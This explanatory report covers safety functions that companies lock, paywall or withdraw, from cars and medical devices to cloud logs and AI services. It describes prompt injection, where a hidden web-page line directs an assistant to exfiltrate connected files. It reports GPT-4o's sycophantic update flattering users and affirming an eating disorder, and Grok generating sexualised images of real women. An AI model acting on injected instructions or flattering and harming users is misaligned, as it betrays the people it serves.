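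No federal standard requires lane centering. When Tesla remotely removed Enhanced Autopilot from Alec's used Model S in 2019, it disabled nothing the law required it to install, so the ban on disabling required safety equipment did not apply. The ban also doesn't apply when a Super Cruise subscription runs out or a company shuts off crash notification, which US rules don't require either. It does not cover lenders, so it would not stop a finance company from disabling a car's starter.

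Carmakers now fit automatic emergency braking voluntarily, but NHTSA's rule would make it compulsory from 2029, or from 2031 if the agency adopts its proposed delay. The rule would require a car to avoid hitting a stopped or slower vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. The carmakers' main trade group has challenged the rule in court, arguing among other things that current technology can't meet it.

Once the rule applies, a carmaker won't be able to switch off the required emergency braking when a subscription lapses. The ban probably won't protect the tens of millions of cars that already have emergency braking, because their makers did not install it to comply with a standard. A delay to 2031 would add two model years to that group. NHTSA could still argue that disabling emergency braking remotely creates an unreasonable risk and is therefore a defect, but it would have to prove the risk in each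 case.

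## Medical devices: locked functions, lost servers and abandoned implants

Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in later if something goes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before they are sold, and it also reviews important changes to them. This gives patients more protection against a bad update than drivers have, but it does little to help when a server fails or the maker runs out of money, as people with a glucose monitor and a retinal implant have found.

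### Breathing machines that share their parts

In spring 2020, hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators. Trammell Hudson and several others looked at a cheaper machine that many Americans already had at home, ResMed's AirSense 10. It treats sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and sold for about $600, according to Hackaday's *CPAP Firmware Hack Enables BiPAP Mode; Envisions Use As Temporary Ventilator*. The machine provides continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), a steady pressure that keeps the airway open but does not move air in and out of the lungs. Hospitals had begun using bilevel machines as stand-in ventilators. These raise the pressure when the patient breathes in and lower it when they breathe out, doing some of the work of breathing.

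The group, which called its project Airbreak, reported that the AirSense 10's software already contained the modes of more expensive machines, switched off, and that turning them on made the cheap machine work much like an expensive one. The group also wrote its own mode for sedated patients, which alternates between two pressures at a set breathing rate, and raised the maximum pressure from 20 to 30 centimetres of water, the level that clinical protocols called for. Hudson wrote in *Airbreak.dev* (2020) that the CPAP and bilevel models have the same built-in software and "functionally the same hardware". A few weeks earlier, Giesler (2020) had noted in *Firmware update of CPAP home mechanical ventilators for respiration of COVID19 patients* that three ResMed models differed in name, colour and price but appeared to have the same hardware. Giesler is a professor of medical engineering in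 Nuremberg who once worked for the ventilator maker Dräger.

The group tested the modified machine on instrumented breathing circuits and warned people not to use it on patients. The FDA had not approved the software, and a hospital would also have needed virus filters and a remote control. The group wanted the manufacturers to send an update themselves. By its count, Americans owned about eight million CPAP machines, and almost all of the five million shipped in the previous three years could report usage to doctors and insurers over a mobile connection. Manufacturers can send software over the same connection, so they could have converted chosen machines by serial number without opening them.

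ResMed did not do it. According to ResMed's *Coronavirus* page, a CPAP device "would require significant rework in order to function as a ventilator". On 16 April ResMed (2020) published a longer reply from its chief medical officer, Carlos Nunez, who accepted that turning CPAP machines into bilevel ones was technically possible. But he wrote that testing the change would take time and that hospitals were not asking for modified home machines. ResMed could already build bilevel machines and ventilators at scale, and had committed to tripling its output. Nunez also wrote that people with sleep apnoea needed the machines they had. He did not address the claim that the models share hardware.

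### Why a lock on a treatment differs from a lock on headlights

A breathing mode is a treatment that a doctor prescribes, whereas a driver can buy BMW's high-beam assistant without anyone judging whether it suits them. The FDA clears each device for a stated use, usually through a *510(k)*, a filing in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new filing first.

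The FDA's emergency guidance covered five categories of device and waived the requirement for a new filing only for changes that would not cause undue risk, according to The Regulatory Review's *FDA Relaxes Rules on Ventilators for COVID-19* (2020). Airbreak's developers overstated this when they argued that the guidance gave manufacturers "carte blanche" to update their own breathing machines. FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Ventilators and Accessories and Other Respiratory Devices* also has a section on validating hardware and software changes, so ResMed would still have had to test an update before releasing it.

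Philips Respironics recalled some DreamStation machines because a supplier's programming error could leave them in the wrong mode, such as a bilevel machine set up as CPAP. According to FDA's *Ventilator Recall*, a patient might then not breathe deeply enough, and the agency had reports of three injuries.

A lock that keeps patients from getting a mode nobody prescribed is a safety measure. It also lets a company charge different prices for the same parts, which the safety argument doesn't justify. When a doctor moves a patient from CPAP to bilevel therapy, ResMed could in principle seek clearance to unlock the machine the patient already has. The higher price of a bilevel machine may pay for developing and testing the extra modes, but that is a commercial reason for selling the patient a second machine, not a clinical one.

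### Dexcom's silent night

Dexcom makes continuous glucose monitors for people with diabetes. A sensor worn on the body sends readings to a receiver or to the patient's phone, which sounds an alarm when glucose goes too high or too low. The phone can also send the readings through Dexcom's servers to Follow, an app that up to ten relatives or carers can use. Many parents of children with type 1 diabetes rely on Follow at night, because a child may sleep through an alarm and severely low glucose can be fatal.

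Dexcom's Follow service, which sends patients' glucose data and alerts to their carers, stopped working during the night of 29 to 30 November 2019, over the Thanksgiving weekend. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that Dexcom sent users no alert, so parents had no way to know that they were no longer monitoring their children's glucose. A MedTech Dive follow-up a week later explained that the sensors kept measuring and patients could still read the results on their own receivers or phones.

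*Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage* (Crotti, 2019) retells a New York Times report about a ten-year-old boy whose glucose dropped sharply after he went to sleep that night. His moans woke his brother, who alerted their parents. No one had reported a devastating injury by 2 December, according to *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019).

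Carers normally take a quiet app to mean that the child is fine. One parent wrote on Facebook that they woke at 6 am to find their son had been unmonitored since 1 am, without a single "no data" notification. Follow evidently had a warning for missing data, but it failed along with the service, which suggests that the warning also came from the servers. An alarm run by the carer's own phone would avoid this problem, because it could sound whenever no reading had arrived for, say, twenty minutes, whatever the cause.

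Dexcom posted one of its first updates on Facebook at 8:03 am Pacific time on Saturday, hours after the failure. It didn't warn users until Sunday afternoon that deleting the apps might cause them to malfunction. The warning covered the patient's own monitoring app as well as Follow. Many people start by deleting and reinstalling an app that fails, so a parent trying to repair Follow before the warning could have damaged the part that still worked. Parents asked for push notifications, hourly updates and backup systems, according to Sweet Life's *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage*.

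Dexcom first blamed overloaded servers and said it had released no update or change that could have caused the problem. But two weeks later its chief executive, Kevin Sayer, said the company had been moving to a new cloud platform and had added components that it had not configured properly. When they failed, he said, they disrupted the rest of the system. Most of the service was back by Monday night, but some users had trouble until the middle of the week.

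Under Dexcom's user agreement, customers must rely on the monitor itself when the apps are down, and the company takes no responsibility for outages outside its direct control. Weston Nordgren, whose child has type 1 diabetes, told MedTech Dive that Follow was "a side dish" that families had come to treat as the main course. He is also vice president of the foundation behind Nightscout, a similar open-source program, and he said many families now run both in case one fails. His advice is sound for families, but it places too little responsibility on Dexcom. The FDA considered the cloud software important enough to review before authorising it in October 2014, and Dexcom was then the only company in the US selling a monitor with this kind of remote alert.

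Sayer called the delay in telling customers "unacceptable" and promised messages inside the app and a public status page. The page was running by 12 June 2025, when an outage at Cloudflare and Google Cloud took Follow down again. Dexcom's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025) gives 11:45 am Pacific time for the first notice and 2:02 pm for the return of full service. Customers learned of the failure much sooner than in 2019, and it happened during the American day, when more carers were awake. This time the fault was in systems that Dexcom does not run.

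### The Argus II retinal implant

Dexcom had the money and staff to repair its service, but Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, ran short of both while people still had its implants in their eyes.

The Argus II was for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the retina. A camera on the user's glasses sends images to a small processor, which drives 60 electrodes surgically attached to the retina. European regulators approved it in 2011, and in 2013 it became the first retinal prosthesis with FDA approval, according to *Advances in artificial vision systems*. The system cost about $150,000, not including surgery. Users saw only crude black-and-white shapes, but that could be enough to make out the stripes of a crosswalk, according to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, a paper from January 2026.

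More than 350 people received the Argus II, a bionic eye implant made by Second Sight. The company stopped making it in 2019 for "commercial considerations", MedTech Dive reported, then laid off most of its employees in March and April 2020 and paused technical support the same year. Strickland and Harris (2022), in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants*, describe their year-long investigation for IEEE Spectrum into what had become of the users.

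One of them, Ross Doerr, complained that Second Sight had contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning. On the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled the company's promise of lifetime support and said disabled people learn that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

The implants kept working when Second Sight cut its staff, because they needed no server or subscription. But users lost access to repairs, spare parts, software upgrades and people who could answer a doctor's questions. A broken processor, which the company would once have replaced, could now end a person's sight, and some users went blind again. *An update on visual prosthesis* puts the device's useful life at about five years, so breakdowns were likely in time.

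Support had been part of the case for buying the Argus II. *The cost-effectiveness of the Argus II retinal prosthesis in Retinitis Pigmentosa patients* (2014) modelled costs and benefits over 25 years for a patient implanted at 46, and assumed that users would receive regular software updates, training and rehabilitation. Second Sight paused support six years later. A health insurer relying on the study would have counted many years of benefit that patients could not be sure of getting.

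Second Sight agreed to merge with the French firm Pixium Vision in 2021, but the deal fell through. In 2022 it merged with Nano Precision Medical, whose shareholders got 77% of the combined company. That company, later called Vivani Medical, made Nano Precision's weight-loss implants its main business. It kept the vision work in a subsidiary, Cortigent, which had seven employees in December 2024. Cortigent acknowledged that the 2020 layoffs had made it harder to support Argus II users and their clinics.

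Cortigent's main product is now Orion, which stimulates the brain directly and so could help people whose eyes or optic nerves are too damaged for a retinal implant. Six people received it in a feasibility study. Three asked to have it removed, and one had a seizure.

In July 2026 Vivani agreed to merge Cortigent with ClearOne (Vivani Medical, *Vivani Announces Entry into Merger Agreement*, 2026). ClearOne has sold its conferencing equipment business and had $220,000 in unrestricted cash at the end of 2025. The companies plan to raise $10 million to $15 million, but Koff estimates that reaching a first sale could take ten times as much (*Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, 2026). Someone who agrees to an Orion implant on those terms would be taking nearly the same risk with the maker's finances as Argus II users did. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the Oxford philosopher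 Anders Sandberg asks what a company owes people once its device has become part of their bodies. Second Sight's users had to rely on whichever firm owned the patents to decide that.

### Apple's blood-oxygen readings

Apple lost the Apple Watch's blood-oxygen function in 2024 against its wishes. Masimo, which makes blood-oxygen monitors for hospitals, argued that the watch used Masimo's patented method of measuring oxygen with light. In October 2023 the US International Trade Commission ruled for Masimo and ordered an import ban. The commission must consider public health before imposing such a ban, and it decided that this one could go ahead.

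From 18 January 2024 Apple sold its Series 9 and Ultra 2 watches in the United States with the blood-oxygen function switched off, although they still contained the sensors. Earlier buyers and buyers in other countries kept the function. On 14 August 2025 Apple restored it through a software update. The watch still takes the measurement, but the owner's iPhone now calculates and displays the result. US customs officials had ruled that this version fell outside the import ban Masimo had won in a patent dispute, and Masimo sued the customs agency over the ruling.

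Apple offers blood oxygen readings on its watch for general wellness, not medical use, so it needed no FDA review to remove or restore them. The loss probably harmed few people, because anyone who needs to track blood oxygen for medical reasons can buy a fingertip monitor for a small fraction of the watch's price.

### Heart monitors with a membership

Companies also charge subscriptions for functions that the FDA has cleared. Whoop sells a screenless fitness band that works only with a membership. In 2025 the FDA cleared the band's electrocardiogram function, which checks the heart's rhythm for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular beat that raises the risk of stroke. Whoop offered it only in its most expensive plan, at $359 a year. AliveCor, which makes a pocket electrocardiogram recorder, lets every owner check for atrial fibrillation but detects several other abnormal rhythms only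 for paying members.

AliveCor's split between free and paid functions is the more defensible of the two, because a customer who stops paying still gets the result most likely to lead to treatment. The FDA does not control which functions a company keeps free. Its clearance means the function is safe and effective for its stated use, and does not cover the price or what happens when a membership ends.

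### What the FDA requires when a function changes or stops

A company changing a cleared device's software must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and file a new 510(k) if it could. An update that only closes a security hole usually needs no filing. BMC Medical changed the software of a CPAP system that the FDA had cleared in 2016 to distinguish between types of breathing events. Sleep Review reports that the FDA sent the company a warning letter for not filing again, because the new algorithms affected the information that reaches clinicians.

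Software on a server can also count as a medical device. In a warning letter of 20 May 2026, *3B Medical, Inc. dba Reach Health, Inc*, the FDA treated a cloud program as a device because it works with CPAP machines. By the same reasoning, a maker would probably need FDA clearance before removing a glucose alarm through an update.

Since December 2022 the law has also let companies get changes authorised in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the modifications it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a filing for each. The FDA cleared ResMed's myAir app in May 2025 after 86 days, without such a plan, according to 510k Database's *K250624 myAir*. A significant change to the app would therefore need a new filing.

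If a maker acts to reduce a health risk from a device already in use, it generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days. A *correction*, which can be a software update, fixes the device where it is, and a *removal* takes it away. FDA's *Ventilator Correction* describes a correction in which patients keep their ResMed Astral ventilators, although the agency put the recall in its most serious class. Companies don't have to report changes that only improve a device, so a company and the FDA can disagree over whether an update fixed a danger or improved the product, as Tesla and NHTSA have done.

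Since March 2023, a company that applies to sell a device with software and an internet connection has had to submit a plan for finding and patching security flaws. The rule sets no minimum number of years for patching, and it doesn't cover older devices unless the maker files for them again. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires security support for most connected products, excludes medical devices.

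The FDA does not require a company to keep a device's servers running, stock spare parts or provide customer support. A company that closed an app like Follow might have to report the closure and get the changed product reviewed, but it could still close the app. The FDA can order a manufacturer to repair, replace or refund a device, but only if the device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and there is reason to think the company designed or built it badly by the standards of the time. An implant that worked as intended until the spare parts ran out is unlikely to meet that test. Even if the Argus II had met it, Second Sight had already dismissed most of the people who could have repaired the device.

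## Cloud and AI safeguards that depend on the customer's plan

Cloud customers often lack a protection because they chose a cheaper plan, sometimes without knowing that the difference mattered, whereas Second Sight's patients lost support because the company ran short of money. In 2023 the US State Department caught hackers reading its email largely because it had paid for Microsoft's premium logs. AI companies now vary some safeguards by plan, and in January 2026 the social network X presented a paywall as a safeguard.

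### How the State Department noticed the intruders

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that studies major cyber incidents. The hackers reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

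The hackers didn't need passwords because they could forge the digital tokens that Microsoft issues to prove that a user has logged in. Microsoft signs these tokens with secret keys, and the hackers had one from 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too. By March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

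On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to Exchange Online mailboxes. State could use that log because it had bought the G5 licence, which included Microsoft's premium audit service. Customers without the premium service couldn't see the log.

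State investigated the alerts and contacted Microsoft the same day, although the rule had raised false alarms before and the alerts could have reflected normal activity. By 19 June it knew that the hackers had entered six accounts, some of which belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Microsoft found the other 21 organisations only after State's call, and told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim. Microsoft had revoked the key by the end of the month.

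Microsoft advised customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023 for signs of the same attack. Foley (2023) quotes Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, who pointed out that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could no longer see logs from before June. The intrusion had begun in May. Customers on the more expensive E5 licence could see logs going back to September 2022.

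A customer who can't check for a break-in has to rely on the provider's warning, and some of those warnings failed. Congressman Don Bacon received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password and thought it might be a fraud. He changed the password without using the link, but he didn't learn that someone had broken into his personal email until the FBI contacted him a month later.

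### The board's findings on Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process led to a large outage, and had no system to warn its staff that an old key was still active. Microsoft learned of the theft from a customer. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for this explanation, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

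Charging for logs did not cause the intrusion, since a log can't keep out someone with a valid key, but logs affect how long an intruder can stay unnoticed. State was the first victim to discover the hackers, about a month after they started. If it had bought the cheaper licence, the hackers could have gone on reading for longer, both at State and at the other victims, who learned of the attack through State's report.

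The board told cloud companies that selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop". It recommended a minimum standard under which customers could see every access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself, at no extra charge. The provider would keep these records for at least six months by default. The board expected that many customers would still have to buy tools to analyse them. State had needed the right licence and also someone to write the rule and take an ambiguous alert seriously.

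### CISA's case for free logs

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the US government's civilian cyber defence, had been pressing Microsoft about charging extra for security logs before the intrusion. *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, a July 2023 blog post by Goldstein, a senior CISA official, argues that organisations need to know about an intrusion while it is still under way, and that making them pay more for the necessary logs is "a recipe for inadequate visibility". Under CISA's wider principle, Secure by Design, a product should be secure when the customer gets it, and the maker should not sell the basic protections separately.

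CISA's position is especially strong for logs, because a department that pays for the premium log and spots an intruder also protects organisations that did not pay. Buyers have little reason to count that benefit when comparing plans, so they will probably buy too little logging if left to choose.

Microsoft agreed to change most of this in July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the attack. According to its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, customers of the standard audit service would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log previously available only to premium customers. Microsoft also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days, close to the six months that the board later recommended. Premium customers kept longer retention, analysis features and better ways to import logs into other tools. CISA's director,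 Jen Easterly, said CISA and Microsoft had been working on the change for over a year, so the intrusion may only have sped it up.

The rollout was slow. It started in September 2023, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reported that it reached all federal agencies, whatever their licence, in February 2024. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how to enable the new logs and search them for intruders. After the board's report, Microsoft promised "even more robust sensors and logs", Fortune (2024) reported. CISA has since archived Goldstein's post and the playbook announcement, under a notice that archived pages may not reflect current policy.

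The agency made a similar complaint about single sign-on, which lets employees use one well-protected login for all their work services. CISA's *Barriers to SSO Adoption for SMB* (2024) found that software companies often include it only in premium plans, which cost more per user and require a minimum number of users. Small firms therefore pick cheaper plans without it. Dropping the charge would solve only part of the problem, because setting up single sign-on also takes time and technical skill that many small firms don't have.

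### Which AI safeguards come with every plan

OpenAI launched free parental controls for all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent links their account to a teenager's. The teenager has to accept the link and can undo it at any time, though the parent is notified if they do. Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and sexual or violent roleplay, and the parent can set hours when it won't work or remove features such as image generation. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if they see acute distress. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity, according to *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of the announcement.

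Privacy controls depend more on the type of account than on the price. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the company trains its models on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns this off, but doesn't train on Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces by default. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its Claude assistant. Users on its most expensive individual plan have to opt out of training just as free users do, while companies on the Team plan don't have to. An OpenAI user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may hand over the whole conversation for training, even after opting out.

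An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which covers software that sends requests to Google's Gemini models, separates paid from unpaid use. Under the unpaid terms, Google may use whatever developers submit to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it after Google has disconnected it from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit sensitive or personal information. Someone who types a medical question into a small free app built on the unpaid service will probably never see that warning.

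#### Lockdown Mode

When an AI assistant can read web pages and files, an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called *prompt injection*. A hidden line on a web page might tell the assistant to look through the user's connected files and send the contents to the attacker's server. OpenAI released Lockdown Mode in February 2026 to make it harder to send data out this way. With the mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also can't download files or run Agent Mode, in which it carries out tasks by itself.

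According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still enter a conversation and distort an answer. The company doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent data leaks, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, its coding assistant.

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026, to customers on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Personal accounts and small businesses that sign up online got it from 4 June, almost 16 weeks later. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* confirms that this included free accounts.

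OpenAI had described the mode as meant for a small group, such as executives at prominent organisations, and "not necessary for most users". That is probably true, since the mode removes features many people use every day. But a lawyer or journalist who works alone may have files just as confidential as an executive's. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and Business also paid for the service, but had to wait because their accounts were small or personal. Some of the delay may have been technical, because OpenAI may have needed to build a somewhat different version for personal accounts. In large workspaces an administrator decides which connected apps stay on, while on a personal account the mode itself has to block live access to outside services.

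#### Logs for administrators

Like Microsoft before 2023, AI companies reserve detailed logs for their larger customers. OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform, which supplies records of activity in a ChatGPT workspace, only to Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI keeps the data for 30 days, so customers who want a longer record must download it regularly. In December 2025 it added logs of sign-ins and administrators' actions.

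Anthropic includes single sign-on in its Team plan but reserves audit logs and control over data retention for Enterprise. Enterprise requires at least 20 seats, or 50 if bought through the sales team, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* A firm of twelve that has connected Claude to its email and shared files would have to pay for eight unused seats to get the logs. An Enterprise customer that downgrades to Team loses the logs.

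Google also divides these tools by edition. *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the editions whose administrators can search Gemini records in the security investigation tool, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. In June 2026, Google let organisations that use its Vault archive set retention rules and legal holds for Gemini app conversations (Google, 2026).

The providers' own pages listed these safeguards on the dates shown:

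| Safeguard | Individual accounts | Organisations | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | All plans | Not aimed at them | September 2025 |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | All plans from June 2026 | Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers from February 2026, small Business accounts from June | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT chats kept out of training | If the user opts out | By default | November 2026 |
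| ChatGPT compliance logs | No | Enterprise and Edu | June 2026 |
| Claude incognito chats | All plans | All plans | November 2026 |
| Claude chats kept out of training | If the user opts out | By default | November 2026 |
| Claude single sign-on | No | Team and Enterprise | November 2026 |
| Claude audit logs and retention controls | No | Enterprise only | November 2026 |
| Gemini app retention rules and legal holds | No | Customers with Google Vault | June 2026 |

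### Is it fair to charge for these?

Some of these tools, such as role-based access, make sense only for organisations, because a person with one account has no employees to manage. Some would work against an individual user. Google's Vault rules override a user's deletion settings, which helps a company that must keep evidence for a lawsuit but takes control away from the employee who wrote the messages.

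This explains why a free account has no legal holds, but not why a firm of twelve on Anthropic's Team plan can't see its audit logs, since that firm also has staff, administrators and confidential data. The Team plan gives administrators analytics on how much colleagues use Claude, but not the log that records user actions and access to data.

Cost is a better argument, up to a point. Storing records of every action for thousands of users costs money, and Microsoft pointed out that customers differ in how long they want to keep logs and which tools they use to analyse them. A company can reasonably charge for years of storage or for advanced analysis. But Microsoft gave standard customers six months of the most useful logs, which suggests that it could always have afforded to include the basic records. OpenAI pays trained staff to review self-harm alerts on free accounts, which must cost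 far more per case than storing a log entry.

The price of a safeguard may also reflect what large customers are willing to pay. Whatever the reason, the smallest organisations end up least able to notice a break-in, and they are also the least likely to have security staff who would notice it some other way.

### The Grok paywall

For about two weeks around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real women to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Some of the images appeared to show children. Grok posted the results publicly on X. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, compared with an average of 79 new ones on the five other leading sites for such images. Her figures appear in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit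 Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026).

On 9 January Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The feature had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The reasoning seems to have been that the police could trace subscribers who made illegal images, because they had given X a name and payment details. Musk had said that users who made such images would face the same consequences as people who upload illegal content.

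The British prime minister's office called the change "insulting" to victims and said it "simply turns" a tool for making unlawful images "into a premium service". It also said the change proved X "can move swiftly when it wants to", TechSpot reported. The day before, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem, and regulators in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries.

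After the paywall, Grok posted noticeably fewer explicit images, since most X users had no subscription. But the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood pointed out that people who didn't pay could still generate images in the separate Grok app and on its website. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that abusers can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing them afterwards doesn't stop the image from being made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid verification. She also said that X removed her own verified status after she complained publicly, without refunding her $8 monthly fee.

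Within a week X went further and announced that Grok's account on the site would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. This was much closer to what the critics had asked for, because it restricted the harmful output whether or not the customer paid.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted customers

AI companies also sometimes loosen safeguards for particular customers. Someone who defends computer networks, for example, may need help with attack techniques that a provider would refuse to explain to the public. The provider can check who the customer is and what the work involves, give them a model with fewer restrictions, and withdraw access if they misuse it. X used part of this idea in its paywall, but a credit card shows only that somebody can pay, so it doesn't replace a check on the person and the purpose.

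Customers can also lose a privacy protection in exchange for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes, including one called Daybreak Blue, support what OpenAI describes as "more sensitive work". During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. It says this helps strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Closer monitoring is a fair condition for fewer restrictions, but training on the content goes beyond monitoring. Security researchers who handle clients' confidential code should know about it before they start a session.

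## AI models changed or withdrawn while people rely on them

Even a ChatGPT Enterprise customer with every safeguard available on its plan doesn't have a copy of the AI model. ChatGPT users get whatever model OpenAI is running that day, whereas a car that misses an update keeps its old software.

### Fixed versions and moving names

A provider can change an AI service without changing the product name. It can train the model further, rewrite the *system prompt* (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), adjust the filters around the model, or send conversations to a different model.

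Developers have a little more control. They reach a model through an API, an interface that takes requests from other programs, and can often choose a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, that the provider promises not to change. Other API names point to a version that changes over time. One of these, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was then using. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and by August the newest dated version was still the one from November 2024, so developers who preferred the GPT-4o of late 2025 could not keep using it.

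Providers retire fixed versions too. In February 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether a model would disappear from the company's cloud at the end of March, and wanted to switch "before my prod goes down", meaning the live service (*Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). Users can keep a model indefinitely only if they download an open-weight one and run it on their own machines, but then the developer can't repair its faults remotely.

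### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024. By the following spring, the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI began releasing another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg.

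By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

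OpenAI's review describes what its checks missed:

- The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's own written rules for its models discourage it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
- A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
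- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up clicks and preferences, and so rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial.

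Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users couldn't have known to be careful. The company promised to announce future updates, "subtle" or not, with their known limitations, and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch.

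OpenAI chose to publish the review, which is unusually frank. Nobody checks fixes to faulty ChatGPT updates the way NHTSA checked Tesla's Autopilot recall.

### Replacement, protest and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

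Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Another, who had named the model Hugh, wrote "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". A third wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Japanese users reacted similarly, and one in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of having cried all morning.

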